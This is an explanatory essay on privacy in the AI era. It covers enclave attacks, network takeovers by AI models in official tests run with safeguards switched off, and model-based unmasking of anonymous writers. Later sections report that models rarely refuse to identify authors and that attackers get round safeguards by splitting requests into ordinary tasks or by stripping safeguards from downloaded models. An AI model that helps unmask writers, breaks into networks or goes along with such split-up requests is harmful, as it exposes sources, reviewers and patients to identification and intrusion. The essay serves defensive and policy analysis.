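McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: random padding, grouping words together and dummy packets. Each lowered the attack's score by only about four or five points out of 100 on the models they highlight, and the dummy packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping words helped more on most other models. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, and the researchers think the remaining leak is probably impractical to exploit with current methods. Sending the complete answer in a fixed-size block would hide far more, but users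 would have to wait for it.

### Secure enclaves

Cloud companies usually have to decrypt data to process it, which exposes it to whoever controls the server. Intel and AMD sell processors with secure enclaves, areas that are supposed to be unreadable even to the server's owner. The processor encrypts everything it stores in the enclave's memory. It also signs a statement identifying the program that is running, so customers can check the program remotely before sending any data.

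In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a device placed between the processor and its memory. One device cost about $50 to build, and the others cost less than $1,000 each. The attacks didn't break the cipher. To save time and memory, the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so someone watching the memory can see when a value repeats. Using TEE.fail, researchers extracted keys that sign the processor's statements, which would let a server's owner pass off an ordinary program as a protected one.

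Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to resist this kind of physical attack. An adversary who can reach the server only over the internet can't carry out such an attack. But the cloud company's staff can reach the hardware, and so can a government that seizes it. Many customers buy enclaves to keep these people out.

### Taking over the device

An adversary who controls the nurse's phone doesn't need traffic patterns, because the phone has to decrypt messages to display them. Malicious software with full control of the phone can read everything she can and copy the stored keys. A one-time pad wouldn't help, because its unused pages would be on the phone too. This attack exposes more than any other way around sound mathematics, since it reveals the content of messages and often years of history.

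AI has made such attacks much easier to automate. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

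Three things made the test easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Real products have also proved harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest.

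Even so, the result matters for any data that an organisation encrypts but uses every day. The nurse's hospital may encrypt its disks, but its computers need the keys so that staff can read patients' records. An adversary who takes over the network can read them as staff do, so disk encryption protects the records mainly from someone who steals a disk. The hospital can keep its keys in a separate device that never releases them, but an adversary inside the network may still use that device to decrypt records, one after another. Only data and keys that the hospital has deleted everywhere are out of reach.

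The cost of an attack matters, as it does for unmasking pseudonyms. If an attack costs $50, or even $5,000, a local newspaper or small clinic can no longer hope that nobody will bother to attack it.

### Repairing the software

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. Each patch permanently removes a way in for everyone who installs it. AI can also watch for intruders. Alias Robotics, which sells security software, says that adding AI defenders to simulated networks cut attackers' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 55%. RAND recommends including active defenders in future tests in *AI agents put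 offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

So far, attackers seem to be benefiting from AI sooner than defenders. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital, for example, has to check that an update won't disable its scanners, while an intruder can simply try things. Nobody had then observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none used a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations that install updates and protect their passwords would therefore have stopped many of them.

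Patching removes one flaw at a time, and nobody knows how many remain. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaws. Programmers write a precise specification, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. The US military's research agency later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of the helicopter's computer, but they couldn't get from there into the critical parts.

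A correct proof, such as those for the one-time pad, holds against any adversary as long as its assumptions are true. But the specification may leave something out, and the hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks showing that most modern processors leaked data through timing effects that programmers had not considered. Large systems are also hard to verify, since the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took around 200,000 lines, and Linux has more than 30 million lines of code. AI models that write proofs could greatly reduce the work of verification, so it may become practical to verify the most sensitive components, such as those that handle keys, long before it is practical to verify a whole phone.

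### People who disclose

Verified software on both phones wouldn't stop the journalist from showing the nurse's message to an editor. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed plans for air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One of them had added the editor of *The Atlantic* by mistake, so he received the plans even though the encryption worked properly.

An adversary can also cause such mistakes. For example, a language model that has seen messages from the nurse's sister could imitate the sister's style and ask the nurse for a password. Organisations are more exposed than individuals because the adversary has to deceive only one of the people with access. If each of 50 employees with access has an independent 2% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If a more persuasive adversary raises each person's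 chance to 10%, the chance that at least one is fooled rises to 99.5%.

Other adversaries can use coercion instead of deception. A court can order a journalist to name a source, an abusive partner can demand an unlocked phone, and British law allows up to two years in prison for refusing a lawful demand for an encryption key, or five in national-security cases. Someone who holds only one share of a divided key can't reveal the whole key, even under pressure. But the nurse could still be pressed to reveal what she remembers telling the journalist.

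## What can individuals and institutions realistically shield?

People's ability to protect their privacy depends mostly on how much they have already disclosed. Strangers may have copied anything that has been public for years, and models may have learned from it, so deleting the original gives only limited protection. People have more control over what they disclose next, because an adversary can't combine old facts with a new one that stays undisclosed. The safest facts are those nobody has recorded, although an adversary may still infer some of them from other people's data.

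Many popular precautions protect something that the likely adversary doesn't need. The table compares three people who want to hide different things.

| Person | Likely adversary | Reduces the risk | Mainly reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional commenter | someone with a cheap search program | separate accounts for separate subjects | private browsing; hiding an internet address |
| Prolific blogger with a secret account | anyone with a strong model | posting rarely, then abandoning the account | a new username; deleting the blog |
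| Source contacting a journalist | an employer with access logs | passing on only what many colleagues know | an encrypted app on a work phone |

### The occasional commenter

Suppose Omar lives in a city of a million people and comments online about once a month. Over the years he has mentioned five facts about himself, each true of one resident in 20. If the facts are independent, only about 0.3 residents would fit all five by chance (1,000,000 / 20⁵), so he is probably the only one who does. If he had posted two of the facts from one account and three from another, about 2,500 residents would fit the first account and 125 the second.

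Opening a new account for a sensitive subject therefore helps a lot and costs nothing, as long as Omar chooses a new username and picture and doesn't repeat the old facts. A model is unlikely to recognise his writing, since he has published so little. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide his internet address from the forum, but someone trying to identify him from his comments doesn't need the address. Private browsing only stops his own computer from keeping a history.

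### The blogger with a secret account

Lena has blogged under her own name for fifteen years and has a secret account where she writes about her drinking. Models have probably learned her style, her opinions and much of her life. Deleting the blog now wouldn't change those models, and a new username wouldn't hide anything in her writing that they recognise.

The number of secret posts matters more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of identifying Lena from each post, independently of the others, and its wrong answers are scattered among many other people. An attacker can then look for a name that comes up at least twice. The chance that Lena's name does is 8% with five posts and 82% with 30. She would be safer writing a few short posts and then abandoning the account.

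Someone who posts anonymously could hide her style better by having a model write the posts than by rewriting them by hand, but her story might still identify her. She could test a draft by asking a model who wrote it, though she would have to use a connection that doesn't reveal her name, and the company running the model would receive the text. Even if that model can't identify her, a later one might. If someone accuses her of writing the posts, she can point out that models can imitate her style, but an employer or a spouse may not need proof.

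### The source

A nurse who contacts a journalist faces an adversary with far fewer suspects. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed a classified report to a news site. The journalists showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine, and creases suggested that someone had printed it. Records showed that six people had printed it and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. Investigators didn't have to break any encryption or analyse anyone's writing.

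The hospital's computers probably also record who opens each file. If only four people have opened the report on medication errors, the hospital has four suspects as soon as the journalist quotes it. If the nurse waits until managers have presented the report to 60 staff, including her, there are 59 other possible sources. She could also tell the journalist which documents to request officially, so that the published copy doesn't come from her.

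A hospital employee who talks to a journalist should use her own phone, away from the hospital's network, and ask the journalist to paraphrase her. An encrypted app is worth using, but on a work phone the hospital may be able to read the screen. Disguising her writing style matters only if the hospital will see her words. These precautions could work well against a hospital, which can't see phone company records or traffic outside its own network, but they would be much weaker against a government that can.

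### What institutions can do

An institution has more options, because it decides what to collect and who can see it.

| Measure | What it shields | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting a fact | that fact, from everyone who attacks the institution | whatever others hold or can infer |
| Deleting records | old records, from future intruders | earlier copies, and models trained on them |
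| Letting researchers ask questions without seeing records | raw records, from the researchers | raw records, if an intruder takes over the system; some facts, through the answers |
| Releasing differentially private figures | each person's contribution, up to the limit set by ε | the raw records behind the figures |
| Splitting data among independent holders | raw records, from any one holder | everything, if enough holders collude; some facts, through the results |

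A 2023 UN handbook for statistics offices distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that whoever does a calculation can't see the data that go into it. Output privacy means that the results don't reveal more about those data than the people who supplied them allow. Splitting data provides input privacy and differential privacy provides output privacy, so an institution may need both. The handbook says that no known technique is a complete solution, and it advises applying these techniques as close to the data's owner as possible, before the data reach anyone else.

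Not collecting a fact is the only measure in the table that leaves nothing to steal. Deletion limits how much an intruder can take at once. A hospital that treats 50,000 new patients a year and keeps each patient's record for 30 years holds 1.5 million records. If it kept them for eight years, it would hold 400,000. But it has to delete the backups too, or the intruder can take those instead.

### A hospital

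A hospital must record patients' illnesses to treat them, but it can stop asking for facts it never uses, such as a patient's employer. It can also limit how fast anyone can read records. If each account can open 60 records an hour, an intruder with one stolen password would need almost two years to copy a million. An intruder with 100 passwords would need only a week, so the hospital also needs staff who respond to alarms and a limit on the total opened across all accounts. These limits may not work at all if an intruder has taken over the computers that enforce them.

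Researchers rarely need to see individual records. In England, OpenSAFELY lets them write programs that run on the computers that hold tens of millions of patients' records. They receive only summary results that staff have checked, and OpenSAFELY publishes a log of the programs they ran, which helps others detect misuse. Someone could still learn about one patient by comparing results for two groups that differ only by that patient. Differential privacy can limit this by adding random noise to the results.

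If a company offers the hospital "differentially private" software, the hospital needs to know what that guarantee covers. NIST's 2025 guidelines for evaluating such claims arrange the questions in a pyramid, with the value of ε and the unit it protects at the top. A small ε means little if any layer below fails, for example because the software has bugs, the system is insecure or the wrong people can see the raw data.

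Even a true claim of ε = 1 can guarantee almost no protection. If the company applies that limit separately to each visit in each monthly report, a patient with five visits on file all year could have a total limit of 60 (5 visits × 12 reports).

### A statistics office

A statistics office can keep its raw data on well-guarded computers, but it exists to publish results, so its main problem is output privacy, or limiting what those results reveal about individuals. Differential privacy offers the clearest guarantee, but the US Department of Commerce's ban on adding noise rules it out for the Census Bureau. The Bureau can still publish fewer and coarser tables, and let approved researchers work with detailed records under supervision.

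An office can also avoid collecting some data. The UN handbook gives the example of estimating tourism from mobile phone locations, which phone companies must protect. With multiparty computation, the companies and the office could calculate the totals without the office holding anyone's movements. But an adversary could still reconstruct records from enough exact totals, however securely they were calculated.

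### A conference that promised anonymity

A conference that promised its reviewers anonymity in 2020 can't fully keep that promise, because each paper's authors already have its reviews. It can delete its record of who wrote what, which protects reviewers from an intruder but not from an author who uses a language model to identify them from their reviews. Taking down the public list of reviewers would make it slightly harder for newcomers to identify them, but others may already have copies.

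The conference could have a model rewrite future reviews before authors see them. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 named 41% of reviewers from the original text and 16% after rewriting. At those rates, its chance of naming at least one of a paper's four reviewers would fall from 88% to 50%, assuming independent guesses. The conference could also show authors only a short summary of all the reviews. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary private reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which summarize the other reviews and are much shorter. But all the meta-reviews came from two people, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

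Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, doubts that many more reviewers will sign their names, because signing is usually a privilege of senior people with secure jobs. Those people may also be the easiest to identify. In the study's small private set, Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior reviewers from 66% of their ordinary reviews, compared with 23% for the other four contributors. A junior reviewer who criticises a powerful author has more to lose, and a later model may identify them too.

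Weinberg also raises the possibility of crowd-sourced reviewing or AI reviewers, which have no identity to protect. He cites a study of quantitative social science papers in which AI-written reviews were better than those of well-paid experts. A reader replied that philosophy already relies partly on an honour system, because reviewers could nearly always find out who wrote a paper. That is encouraging, but an author whose paper has just been rejected has a stronger motive to find out who reviewed it.

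A conference can still promise not to reveal its reviewers' identities and to punish authors who try to identify them. It should also tell reviewers that it can't prevent such attempts, so they can decide what to write.

### What the law counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations can do with personal data but doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data are personal if they relate to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation must consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost and time involved, and on current technology and its development, according to the regulation's preamble.

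*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), known as EDPS v SRB, concerns comments from people who lost money when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected the comments and sent some of them, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them it would share the comments.

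The court held that opinions automatically relate to the people who express them because the two are so closely linked. It also held that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for everyone. The comments could be personal data for the SRB, which could look up the writers' names, but not for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify them. The SRB's duty to inform people still applied when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify the writers.

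In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a broad version of this idea into the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPS said this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", and member states rejected the change. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warns in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that organisations can often identify people in pseudonymised data by combining or sharing datasets.

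The member states agreed a different position on 21 October. They would keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An earlier draft said that pseudonymised data aren't personal for an organisation that can't identify the person (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The European Parliament still has to settle its own position before the two sides can negotiate, so the law hasn't changed yet.

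The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, has drafted guidance on anonymity. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that an organisation can either assume that everyone is able to use any available technique, which is simpler and stricter, or assess what each relevant organisation is reasonably likely to do. Either way, it must check whether anyone could single out an individual record. The two approaches should give similar answers for a public release, since anyone could try to single out records in it.

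US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, offer hospitals two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not actually know that the rest could identify someone. It can keep the year of a treatment, for example, and the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone using reasonably available information is "very small".

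### When identification gets cheap

Anonymous data can become personal data, even if the data stays the same, when it gets cheaper to identify the people in it. Paying investigators to identify everyone in a company's 10,000 detailed but nameless profiles might once have seemed unreasonable, but a program could now process them for at most $40,000. In the SRB case, Deloitte received free-text comments. A recipient of similar comments today could ask a model to name the writers, so whether the comments were personal data might depend on which model the recipient used and how much the writers had published.

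Participants at an EDPB event wanted organisations to reassess anonymity every two to three years, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. That interval may be too long, given how quickly models are getting better at identifying who wrote a text. Participants also warned that contracts may not be enough when the parties have different technical abilities.

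The Safe Harbor list gives hospitals certainty, but it doesn't change when attacks improve, so a patient's unusual story can stay in a record that is legally de-identified. Expert Determination can adapt if the expert considers both current tools and ones that may appear after the release.

If regulators apply the EU test strictly, it may eventually cover nearly all detailed records about individuals. People would keep their legal rights over more data, but organisations would have less reason to remove names if the same rules applied either way. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving organisations lighter duties when they partly protect data, without calling that data anonymous.

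The test also depends on what is legal. In *Breyer* (2016), the same court held that a method isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. A ban on re-identification can therefore make data legally anonymous even though criminals could identify everyone in them. Organisations should not treat the legal test as a measure of what an adversary can do.

### Restricting access and use

Rules can protect some information that technology no longer can. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how quickly anyone can download users' data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make attacks on whole forums slower and more expensive, but they would do little to stop someone investigating one person, who needs only a few pages. They also wouldn't remove archives that already exist.

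Developers can train models to refuse requests to identify an author, but current models rarely refuse. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused for fewer than 2% of the documents, and the other models refused for even fewer. More reliable refusals would stop many curious people, who would simply paste in a text and ask who wrote it. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about stopping determined attackers this way, because their own method splits the work into ordinary tasks such as summarising a profile and ranking search results. Li also split up the work to get around safeguards when identifying scientists.

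Attackers can also download a model and remove its safeguards. For now, they would lose some accuracy by doing this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model in that test, identified the writers of just 5% of the conference reviews. Limits on the strongest models could therefore delay attacks, but only until downloadable models catch up.

Governments can punish re-identification. In 2018 Britain made it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the data holder's consent, with a defence for people who test protections responsibly. The law probably deters companies and universities, which have reputations and auditors. It is less likely to deter a stalker, who can run the attack at home without leaving a trace in the victim's data. If unmasking someone is worth $10,000 to an attacker who has a 1% chance of being caught,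 the fine would have to exceed $1 million to make the attack unprofitable.

Limiting what people may do with information can work better, because decisions are easier to observe than inferences. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, including relatives' test results. It helps the woman who declined a Huntington's test, even if her son's result reveals what hers would have been. But it doesn't cover life insurance, and an employer may hide its real reason for rejecting someone.

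Social norms help when others can see a violation. Public disapproval helped end consumer sales of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera. But nobody can see a colleague ask a model who wrote an anonymous complaint. Even so, most people wouldn't search a friend's unlocked computer when nobody is watching. A norm against unmasking anonymous writers could likewise protect people from acquaintances, though it would do little to stop a government.

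### The case for optimism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that technology could eventually improve privacy. He distinguishes between social privacy, which is privacy from family and community, and institutional privacy, which is privacy from governments and companies. He says social privacy has mostly grown over the past two centuries. People used to share bedrooms and had to take health questions to someone they knew. People are now richer and can afford separate rooms, and anyone online can look up birth control or explore religious doubts without their family knowing. But institutional privacy has declined, because records and computers let institutions learn far more about everyone.

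He blames much of that decline on information being "lumpy". A guard who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb has to open it, and so sees everything else inside. A trained dog can detect the bomb without revealing the rest. Software can do something similar. Early airport body scanners showed staff detailed images of passengers' naked bodies, while later software showed only a simple outline and whether the person might be carrying a weapon.

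Multiparty computation could go further, because the institution would never hold readable data. Estonian researchers used it to study whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate. They combined education and tax records without either agency giving them the records. If AI systems could do the work staff now do and run this way, institutions could provide many services without learning anything about the people who use them.

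The most obvious obstacle is that these methods are still far too slow and difficult for most uses, as Ben Garfinkel acknowledges. He expects AI to keep eroding institutional privacy in the near term. Automation alone is a weaker protection. If a hospital's AI reads every record so that staff don't have to, the hospital still has the records, and an intruder can take them.

A more serious objection is that hiding the data doesn't limit what a government can use it to find out. Suppose police want to find a bank robber by listing the phones that were near all three robbed banks. Multiparty computation could give them that list without revealing anyone else's movements. But a government could use the same program to list the phones near three protests. Independent organisations could prevent this by refusing to take part, if the government lets them refuse.

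Companies that profit from personal data may also have little reason to adopt these methods. Ben Garfinkel replies that the methods would at least make it harder for companies to claim they need the data to provide a service. That would give regulators a stronger case for banning unnecessary collection, but someone would still have to pass and enforce the ban.

His argument also offers less to people who have already spoken in public. The private exploration that he counts as a gain in social privacy often happens on forums, under pseudonyms. A relative with an ordinary language model may now be able to recognise the doubter from their posts, and secure computing cannot hide posts that are already public.
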